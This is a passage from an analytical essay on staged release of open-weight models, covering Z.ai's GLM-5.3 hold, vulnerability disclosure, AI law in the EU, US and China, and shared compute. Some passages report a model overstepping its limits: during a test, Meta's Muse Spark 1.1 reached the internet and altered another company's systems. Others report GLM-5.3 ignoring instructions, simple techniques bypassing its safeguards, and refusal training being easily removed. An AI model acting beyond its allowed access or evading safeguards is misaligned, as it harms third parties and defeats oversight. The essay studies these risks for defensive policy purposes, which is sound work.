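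| Public weights | How people use and change the model, as far as they reveal it | Nothing | The results inform decisions about the next model |

The first step is like a security researcher privately warning a software company before publishing a flaw. Partners can try the model on their own code, including private code, and fix the flaws it finds. The developer can end a partner's access only if the model stays on the developer's computers, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed.

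When the public can use the hosted model, the developer sees what a much larger and less friendly group tries to do with it. The results are easy to misread, because even filters that block 99% of harmful requests don't make the weights safe to publish. It is more useful to know what the blocked users wanted and whether the model could have provided it.

Hosted fine-tuning gives customers many of the benefits of open weights while letting the provider monitor them and close their accounts. Thinking Machines acknowledges that hosted fine-tuning allows worse misuse than ordinary hosted access. The company has a commercial interest in this step because it runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, but defenders do benefit from fine-tuning. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

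Vetted researchers can examine the weights directly and learn things they could not discover by prompting the model. Thinking Machines says researchers only know how shallow refusal training is because they could study open weights. A small vetted group will probably discover less than the whole research community, but the developer can act on the group's findings before publishing anything.

A developer can skip some steps and doesn't have to finish by publishing the weights. But it can't spend too long on each step, because defenders learn little of lasting use from a model once attackers have more capable tools.

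*Staged release* argues that staging probably adds little for hosted models if a company already tests its models and monitors its users well. Most new models improve only slightly on earlier ones, so there is seldom a large jump for staging to smooth out. The post makes an exception for models close to enabling catastrophic misuse. This argument applies less to open weights, because the developer can't correct a mistake after releasing them.

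### GLM-5.3 and its two-week hold

Z.ai tried a short version of this approach with GLM-5.3. When it launched the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios reported that Z.ai would use the time to test and strengthen its controls, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments.

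A researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Concordia AI is not completely independent of Z.ai, since researchers from Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai staff.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changed the weights, so two weeks spent improving the other systems did little to make the downloadable version safer. The hold's main possible benefit was giving defenders time.

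Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. It is therefore a little odd that the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the model's hacking skills "emergent" and says they "developed faster than we expected". A developer that trains a model for a skill can expect some improvement, and could start preparing defenders before the training ends.

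On launch day, Z.ai also opened a public ledger of flaws that its models had helped to find. Four days later, the ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to noze's technical review *GLM-5.3* (2026). Of these flaws, 1,097 were critical or high-severity. The details of 2,383 (98%) were still under embargo, meaning that the people who knew them had agreed not to publish them yet.

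Axios had already reported more than 2,400 flaws on launch day, so nearly all of this searching took place before the hold began, and the two weeks were useful mainly for repairs. Some embargoed flaws may already have fixes, but the ledger doesn't show how many.

Z.ai released the weights on 28 August and acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used them. By early September, the model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month. It also listed 37 compressed versions, which are easier to run on cheaper machines.

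### What followed the release

The first major outside assessment of GLM-5.3 came from the US government's CAISI on 17 September. CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic published that paper on 29 September with its own test results.

Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

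Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

The exploit results are more relevant to Z.ai's decision than the comparison of safeguards by Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. People can train the refusals out of any open model, and the exploit results show what an altered copy could do.

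AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would make it less reliable for attackers and also for companies using it to check their own systems.

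Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, replied to the warnings on 6 October. He noted that, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. He thought people who feared open weights had made a testable prediction, and that it looked likely to be wrong.

### What a lack of known attacks can show

Lambert's observation is good evidence against the most dramatic forecasts. If GLM-5.3 had let thousands of amateurs shut down hospitals and banks at once, people would have noticed within 39 days.

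It is much weaker evidence about a small number of attacks. Nobody can see what people do with a downloaded model, and an attacker has no reason to name the model that helped. Investigators may find the stolen data and the attacker's program without learning what wrote the program. Some intruders also stay hidden for months.

Suppose, as an invented figure, that investigators publicly identify the model behind one attack in ten. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 in three serious attacks, the chance that none would be publicly attributed to it would be 0.9³, or 73%. With 30 attacks, the chance would be about 4%. The absence of known cases would therefore be strong evidence against 30 attacks but very weak evidence against three. If investigators identified the model less often, the public record would be even less informative.

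A month without a disaster is also weak evidence that the risk of a rare one is low. If GLM-5.3 caused one catastrophe every five years on average, most months would still pass without one.

Lambert reconsidered his view on 30 October, after the wave of serious flaws that people called "Black October". He took reports that emergency security teams were under strain as a sign that the system was working. He thought the disruption had mostly affected people who run large digital products, though this could change. Neither side can learn much from such events unless it states in advance how much harm it expects, by when, and how to recognise the model's part in it.

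### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview much more tightly. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. Through Project Glasswing, a small group of trusted organisations used the model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could still change the terms or end anyone's access.

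Fasano and colleagues say the partners found more than 10,000 flaws and gained a head start over malicious actors. That head start lasted until others had a similar model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights 143 days, or just under five months, after Mythos Preview was announced, which fits the lag of four to seven months that AISI had measured for earlier open models. Z.ai held back the weights for only 14 days, but defenders with access to Mythos Preview had effectively had ten times as long to prepare for GLM-5.3.

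Many of the 10,000 flaws that partners found may still need repair. A public dashboard gives clearer figures for open-source software, where Anthropic and outside security firms report flaws that Claude models have found. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes on 22 May. By 2 November, the dashboard showed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects and 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026). The share of flaws fixed had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unfixed flaws had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

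Even reporting the flaws takes a long time. By November the models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94% of those as real. The firms have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and Anthropic says this human review is the slowest part of the process. To save time, Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to the software's maintainers without the firms' review, which leaves some of the checking to the maintainers.

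### How an early leak disrupts disclosure

The embargoes in Z.ai's ledger and Anthropic's reports are both part of coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a maintainer about a flaw privately and publish it after a fix or a deadline. This works only if everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until then.

In October 2026, word leaked early about two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October. Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before the fixes were in place, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget described in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

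By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The rush to install fixes may have prevented worse harm. Even without mass attacks, the leak gave PHP's maintainers less say over when to publish, and website owners had to update at once, restrict their sites or accept the risk.

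A leak becomes more likely as more flaws are embargoed. If each of the 2,383 flaws in Z.ai's ledger had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 91%.

AI also makes embargoes less useful, because attackers may find the same flaw with their own model. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that his open-source projects keep flaws secret for at most 90 days, but that their processes were "bursting at the seams". He was tempted to assume that others could easily rediscover any flaw found with AI, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. Coopersmith replied that other overloaded maintainers, including some on the Linux kernel, seemed to agree. Handling flaws in public would let more people help fix them, but it would also show attackers where to look before a fix exists.

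### How many repairs a head start buys

The number of flaws that people repair during a head start gives a rough idea of its value. The calculation below uses four assumptions:

- **Flaws found:** Defenders know of 2,383 unfixed flaws at the start. This is the number under embargo in Z.ai's ledger, so it will be too high if some already had fixes.
- **Flaws fixed:** Maintainers fix 23 flaws a week. On Anthropic's dashboard, the total rose by 532 in the 164 days between 22 May and 2 November, which is about 23 a week.
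- **Delay:** A fix takes three weeks to reach users. For the Firefox fixes studied in Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the median gap between a fix and its release was 19 days.
- **New flaws:** Nobody finds any more during the head start.

| Length of head start | Flaws fixed | Flaws still open | Fixes that have reached users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 46 | 2,337 (98%) | 0 |
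| 12 weeks | 276 | 2,107 (88%) | 207 |
| 26 weeks | 598 | 1,785 (75%) | 529 |

With a two-week head start like Z.ai's, defenders would produce 46 fixes, none of which would reach users before attackers had the weights. Even after half a year, three-quarters of the flaws would remain unfixed. Fixing all the flaws would take about two years.

If defenders had found ten times as many flaws, maintainers would still fix only 46 in two weeks. On Anthropic's dashboard, reports arrived at about 149 a week, more than six times as fast as fixes. At those rates, the number of known but unfixed flaws would rise from 2,383 to 5,659 in 26 weeks. The software would be hardly any safer. It would be no less secure either, because the flaws were there before anyone found them, but defenders would have a long list of weaknesses to keep secret.

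If maintainers could fix 230 flaws a week, they would clear the original list in less than 11 weeks. Stanley agreed with another contributor that people who use AI to find a flaw should also use it to suggest a fix. That would help, although someone would still have to check that the fix works and doesn't break anything else. Z.ai's offer to scan open-source projects for free is less useful to a maintainer who already has hundreds of unanswered reports.

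Maintainers can also get more from a short head start by fixing the worst flaws first. At 23 a week, fixing all 1,097 critical and high-severity flaws would take 48 weeks, but fixing the 50 most dangerous would take just over two. The 46 fixes from a two-week hold could therefore be worth much more than 2% of the total, if maintainers chose the right flaws and users installed the fixes quickly.

The real rate will vary by project. Anthropic's figures cover only the fixes it knows about, and some maintainers may be handling reports from both Anthropic and Z.ai. A large company that fixes its own software may work much faster than a volunteer.

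The delay before users get a fix became more dangerous once GLM-5.3 was public. A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 built the Firefox attack in Epoch AI's test from published fixes that users had not yet received. It did this for six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing. Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads updates automatically and Mozilla has moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Companies often take many weeks or months to repair their software, so a three-week delay is optimistic for them.

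### How staging fails

If a developer sets no criteria for moving to the next stage, a staged release can become a delay before whatever it had already planned. Thinking Machines admits it still has to decide how to measure whether society is ready for the next step. For a model good at hacking, one useful criterion would be the share of critical flaws for which most users have installed a fix. The number of flaws found is easier to count and more impressive to announce, but it could rise without anyone becoming safer.

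Z.ai promised, before its partners could have finished testing, to release the weights two weeks after launch. A deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry and stops a company from keeping a model private indefinitely while still calling it open, but the date should depend on the test results. Under the 90-day limit that Stanley's projects use, a flaw reported on launch day could stay secret until 12 November, 76 days after attackers could download the model. A developer could instead announce an earliest release date and the conditions that would delay the release.

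The choice of partners determines who gets the protection. Large technology companies are natural first choices because they are easy to vet and have staff who can act on what they learn. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may get many reports but no other help, and a hospital that depends on the program may get nothing until an update arrives. Early access can also give the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors. In Z.ai's ledger, four organisations had submitted 86% of the findings, and one security company, Clouditera, had submitted 56%. Their work covered many projects, so the benefits may have spread more widely than the access did. Adding more partners would make the process fairer but increase the risk of leaks.

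A rival can end a head start at any time, as Z.ai did for Glasswing's partners. Z.ai also undermined its own decision to hold back its larger model by releasing the weights of a smaller one, GLM-5.3 Flash, the same week, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn thought almost anyone with some savings could run Flash continuously, and that it could quite likely attack real services with very little human help. This was a forecast, not a test result, but holding back the larger model does little good if the smaller one is nearly as dangerous.

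Even if nobody can keep dangerous models from bad actors for long, as a Lawfare article argued, a few months can be enough to repair the most dangerous flaws and get the fixes to users. But defenders can't know how long they will have, so they should start with the repairs that would matter most if a rival released its weights tomorrow.

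## Following the laws and government testing schemes that apply to open models

A developer planning a staged release also has to fit legal duties into its schedule. As of the end of 2026, the European Union has the most detailed rules for open models. The US government's review of new models is voluntary and reportedly excludes open-weight models, but some American states have binding laws. China has proposed export rules that would treat open-source releases more leniently than other exports.

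### What the EU requires of open-source models

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets duties for anyone who puts a "general-purpose" model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A model with about one billion parameters typically reaches that level.

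Uploading weights to a public repository counts as putting a model on the market. The developer, not the repository, is then responsible for meeting the duties. If a consortium releases the model, its coordinator is usually responsible.

Open-source models are exempt from three of the basic duties unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
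|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | Yes |
| Test the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
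| Report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | Yes |

The two copyright duties remain because an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal what a developer trained its model on.

Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a model qualifies for the exemptions only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it for free, and its developer publishes its weights, design and instructions for use. A limit on monthly users, like the one in Llama 2's licence, disqualifies a model, as does a research-only licence. A university that chose a research-only licence out of caution would therefore have more paperwork than one that let anyone use its model. Narrow safety restrictions are acceptable if they are proportionate to the risk.

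Developers can verify users' identities for security, but they can't require personal data for other purposes in return for access, because the Commission treats that as a form of payment. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they aren't legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, 100 times the threshold for classing a model as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

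A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the limit or learning that it will. A company that plans a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission months before release. It can argue that its model is less capable than the limit suggests, but it can't cite its safeguards as grounds. The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the case, so the developer shouldn't set a release date that depends on the Commission agreeing.

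The Act lets developers release models without waiting for approval, but the Commission can demand information, test a model, require changes or a recall, and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Since a recall can't reach copies people have already downloaded, testing an open model before release is much more useful than any penalty afterwards.

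### What the EU changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. It mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. This gives more time to companies that build such systems on open models, but the regulation did not delay the duties of those who develop general-purpose models.

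Two other changes took effect on 2 December 2026. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video must now mark their output as artificial, even if they were on the market before August. The EU also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

The ban covers systems designed for these purposes, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce such material without "significant technical modification". This could be a problem for open image generators, because an easily deleted filter like Stable Diffusion's seems unlikely to be enough. The regulation lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards, and both affect the weights themselves. Under the regulation, corrections after misuse should take account of how the developer released the system, including open-source release,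 but this doesn't excuse a release without safeguards.

### The American federal review

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government access certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing them. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites people familiar with the plan, the framework asks companies to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, so open models are exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

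Developers can't easily check this. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Xinhua reported that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply, and that companies and officials may disagree about what counts as "state of the art". A developer with a model that is unusually good at hacking should therefore ask for written confirmation before relying on the exemption.

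Staged release creates another uncertainty, because a company that offers only hosted access at first has a closed model until it publishes the weights. If the company is American and its model is among the best at hacking, the government may expect a review even though the company plans to publish the weights later.

### Whether the review should include open models

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argued that deciding to publish a model's weights shouldn't excuse a company from testing. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no reason to give it less scrutiny, since it could cause the same kind of accident.

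One objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replied that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This only partly answers the objection, because providers of closed models can monitor and stop misuse. Testing open models with their safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, answers it better.

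Critics also doubt that a government could enforce a ban on an open model that failed its review. MacCarthy pointed out that US law applies to Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, so a ban would make a dangerous model much harder for ordinary users to get. He accepted that the ban wouldn't reach companies and computers abroad, and wanted the United States to cooperate with China on this.

A ban is hard to enforce after an open model is released, which is a good reason for the government to review the model beforehand. The delay need not be long. The American and British institutes published their tests of Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were due. But reviewing only American models would miss most of the strongest open ones, which come from China. MacCarthy wanted to make safety testing a condition of access to the US market for every model, including closed and foreign ones.

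### State laws for large developers

State laws distinguish less between open and closed models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing a model's weights counts as deployment.

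A developer of such a model must publish a report on it by the time of release, including its intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

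New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. A company that expects to finish a very large model around the new year should prepare for both laws. It should also check the laws' current wording shortly before release, because New York amended its law after passing it and the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws.

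### The order that suspended two Anthropic models

The US government can act more forcefully against hosted models than against open ones. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to ensure it complied. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

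Anthropic said the government had given no details of its security concern. The company understood that officials believed someone could bypass a safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws, as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported.

The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). It withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) notes that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

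The 18-day suspension supports the argument that closed providers can be single points of failure, but it is much weaker evidence that restricting closed models increases demand for open ones. The news reports on the order and its withdrawal give no figures for customers who switched, and some customers may have waited or used another closed model. Even a rise in downloads of open models would be hard to attribute to the suspension, because GLM-5.2 came out in the same month and Kimi K3 in the next.

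A useful study would compare Anthropic's affected customers with similar companies that had never used the two models. If the affected customers moved more of their work to open models than the others did, and kept it there after 1 July, the suspension probably caused the change.

### China's support for openness and its draft export rules

In July 2026, Chinese leader Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warned against taking this as unconditional support, because in the same speech Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable. China similarly promises "equal emphasis on development and security" in a regulation on generative AI. Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

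Chinese officials can stop a company from publishing weights. Webster inferred that they hadn't considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Open releases also help Chinese companies attract investors and users while a chip shortage limits how many customers they can serve. Webster thought cyber threats to China's own interests might eventually lead to restrictions, but doubted that fear of political dissent would.

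On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft covers running restricted models on computers abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps.

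Weights that are already public appear to be exempt, but a new model that uses a listed technology might need a licence before its first release. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reported that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. A Chinese developer should therefore find out whether its model is covered before it announces a release date.

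### One model, two developers

Suppose a small European university group and a large American company each release the same language model, trained from scratch with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Both publish the weights, the design and instructions under a licence that qualifies as open source.

| Question | University group | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Does the EU Act apply? | Only if the release is part of a commercial activity, which can include giving a model away | Almost certainly |
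| What must it do before uploading the weights? | If the Act applies, prepare a copyright policy and a summary of the training content | The same |
| What would a research-only licence add? | Documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model | The same, plus an EU representative |
| Does the US federal review apply? | No | Apparently not, unless it first offers a closed version that is among the best at hacking |
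| Does California require a report on this model? | No, the model is below the limit | No, for the same reason |

The group should first ask its university's lawyers whether the release is a commercial activity. The company can skip that question and start with the licence. The EU's rules for general-purpose models don't require either to test the model for dangerous abilities, because training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. A model below that threshold can still be dangerous, so meeting these rules doesn't replace a worst-case fine-tuning test.

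If training had taken 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the company would have to notify the Commission, test the model and meet all the other duties for systemic risk. The university would have the same duties if the Act applied to it, but probably far fewer people to do the work. Its maximum fine could be €15 million, while a company with €100 billion in turnover could be fined up to €3 billion.

A university group is more likely to fine-tune someone else's model than to train one this large. The Commission usually treats the group as the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original, or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations for the smaller model in this example. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the group could usually publish its version without taking on any of the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

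## Pooling computing power, data and money

A small university group can reduce the burden of testing and legal work by splitting the costs with others. Companies share costs through consortia, governments pay for computers that many scientists use, and volunteers build models and datasets together on donated machines.

### When sharing the cost makes sense

Pooling works best for things that are expensive to make, that everyone can use once they exist, and that don't give one company an advantage over another. A set of biology tests meets all three conditions, since experts may need months to write it, copying it costs almost nothing, and few customers choose a chatbot because of the tests its developer uses. Pooling is poorly suited to building the best model on the market, because companies compete to own it.

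Computing power is only partly suited to pooling, because two teams can use the same dataset at once but not the same hour on a chip. Sharing chips saves money mainly when each team needs many of them for a short time. A team that uses 64 chips for one month a year leaves them idle for the other eleven, so twelve such teams could take turns using one set.

Even a worthwhile pool can fail because of free riding, which means using the result without helping to pay for it. Suppose a set of safety tests would cost $10 million to build and be worth $4 million to each of five companies. No company would build the tests alone. If all five split the cost, each pays $2 million and gains $2 million overall. But a company that refuses to pay can still use the published tests and gain the full $4 million. If two companies refuse, the other three can still build the tests for about $3.3 million each.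 If a third refuses, the remaining two would have to pay $5 million each, which is more than the tests are worth to them, so nobody would build them.

A private club can prevent free-riding by giving its results only to members. An open project can't, so it depends on governments, donors or contributors who have other reasons to take part.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in 2019 that AI companies may invest too little in safety when they don't cooperate. Some of the harm from an unsafe product falls on people who never bought it, so its maker has less reason to prevent that harm. Every company might prefer that all of them test thoroughly, but each fears being the only one to slow down.

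They thought companies would cooperate more readily if they trusted each other, gained a lot from joint success, lost little when a partner broke its word, gained little by cheating, and would all suffer if nobody cooperated. Companies risk little by developing shared tests, because they still have the tests if their partners leave. They risk much more by jointly promising to delay a release, because a partner that breaks the promise may take the market.

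### The AI Alliance's record

The AI Alliance has grown from just over 50 organisations at its launch in 2023 to more than 200. It began without most of the leading developers of closed models. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business were absent at the start, as Datanami's *The IBM Meta AI Alliance Promotes Safe and Open AI Progress* (2023) pointed out.

The AI Alliance (2025) announced in June 2025 that it had become two non-profits: a research and education lab, and a trade association that can lobby. IBM and Meta became co-chairs of both boards. Under the Alliance's rules, the boards control money and legal matters, while each project's leaders make the day-to-day technical decisions.

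The AI Alliance's research side is free to join, but it expects members to give time, skills or equipment to at least one project. In January 2026 the Alliance charged companies between $1,250 and $75,000 a year to join its trade association. Those dues pay for policy work, advocacy and industry programmes.

The AI Alliance aims to raise more than $100 million in its 2026 campaign, plus 10,000 GPU-years of computing (the use of 10,000 AI chips for a year). Even if 200 members all paid the top rate, dues would bring in only $15 million a year. The Alliance doesn't appear to have published a budget, and there is no public sign of how much the campaign has raised.

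The table compares four of its launch promises with what it has delivered.

| Promise in 2023 | Delivered by late 2026 | No public result found |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tools | An early package of testing software; CUBE, a common format for tests of AI agents | How many developers use them, or whether they have changed a release |
| A catalogue of vetted safety tools | A guide listing tools such as Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian | The results of any vetting |
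| Open data | A catalogue of datasets and a draft standard for recording where data came from | How much the catalogue has improved the models trained on it |
| Highly capable open models | SemiKong, a model for the semiconductor industry | A leading general-purpose model |

The Alliance has produced something in each area, but much of it consists of guides, catalogues and early software. The AI Alliance's *Our First Year* counted 93 projects, including many that members ran themselves. The safety guide also relies heavily on tools that members had already built. Collecting these tools in one place is useful to a small developer, but it is a more modest achievement than building or testing them.

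Five of the 22 projects in the AI Alliance's *Our Work* come under "Safety and Governance", and one of those is a collection of teaching resources. This count doesn't show how the Alliance divides its money or its members' time. None of the main points the Alliance took from its July 2026 webinar was about a safety project. They were about keeping AI open, the trade association, a shared model and ways to join.

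Project Tapestry aims to build that shared model. Each participant trains a copy on its own computers and sends only the weights to the others, so private data stays where it is. In the first trial, which ended on 1 September 2026, organisations in India, Australia and the United States trained models together. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, one problem was that the Indian site, which had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. In another comparison, merging the weights half as often made the result about a third worse.

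Unequal partners may learn little from each other, even when all of them contribute. The Alliance planned to train a small first model from scratch by the end of 2026. It won't attempt a model as capable as those of the leading companies before summer 2027, and then only if it has enough data, money and computing power.

### Public research computing

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computers, data, models and technical help. The US National Science Foundation leads it with 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners. NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

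Taxpayers and technology companies both fund the NAIRR pilot. Nvidia promised $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its cloud platform, and Microsoft promised $20 million in credits for its cloud. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and AI's effects on society. Much of the public computing came from machines NSF already had, as CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* noted, so the pilot partly gave researchers a new way to use existing equipment. NSF also paid for new hardware. One supercomputing centre received 272 advanced Nvidia chips for NAIRR projects, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*.

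There is no single public figure for NAIRR's total cost. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes $655 million for AI, but that also covers research grants and education.

The share of NAIRR's resources that goes to safety work is also unknown. The first call for proposals favoured "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including testing, interpretability and resistance to attack (NAIRR Pilot instructions). The first projects included studies of language model safety, but also maps of permafrost damage and a system for identifying farm pests (SDSC (2024)). The nearest estimate is from FAS's *Trust Issues*, which found that about 10–15% of AI funding from NSF's computer science division went to trustworthy AI between 2018 and 2022. That was before NAIRR existed, and the category included fairness and privacy, so the share for preventing serious harm was presumably smaller.

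Europe's closest counterpart is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together and share time on them. Its planned budget for 2021–2027 is about €7 billion. This covers all kinds of scientific computing, from climate models to drug design, so it can't be compared directly with NAIRR's spending on AI. EuroHPC's "AI Factories" offer computing time and technical help to researchers and start-ups. Here too, no figure was available for the share of this work that concerns AI safety.

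### What a team pays alone and in a pool

In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's new operations centre with a partner in Texas. The operations centre will run NAIRR's website, connect its computers and datasets, and train and support users. The award averages $7 million a year, which excludes the cost of the computing itself.

The pilot reached about 900 teams in two and a half years, or 360 a year. The table divides the centre's annual cost among different numbers of teams, assuming the total cost doesn't depend on how many teams use the centre.

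| Teams sharing the centre | Cost per team each year |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7,000,000 |
| 47 | $149,000 |
| 360 | $19,400 |
| 900 | $7,800 |

A team working alone would realistically hire one engineer, at an assumed $150,000 a year, to find computers, move data and fix problems, rather than build a national service for itself. The shared centre costs less per team than that engineer once 47 teams use it, and about an eighth as much at the pilot's rate of 360 teams.

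The teams don't receive a bill because NSF pays. That removes the temptation to free ride, but it also means that Congress can end the service by cutting the budget. The calculation applies only to the fixed costs. If the number of teams doubles, they still need about twice as much computing.

### EleutherAI and volunteer research

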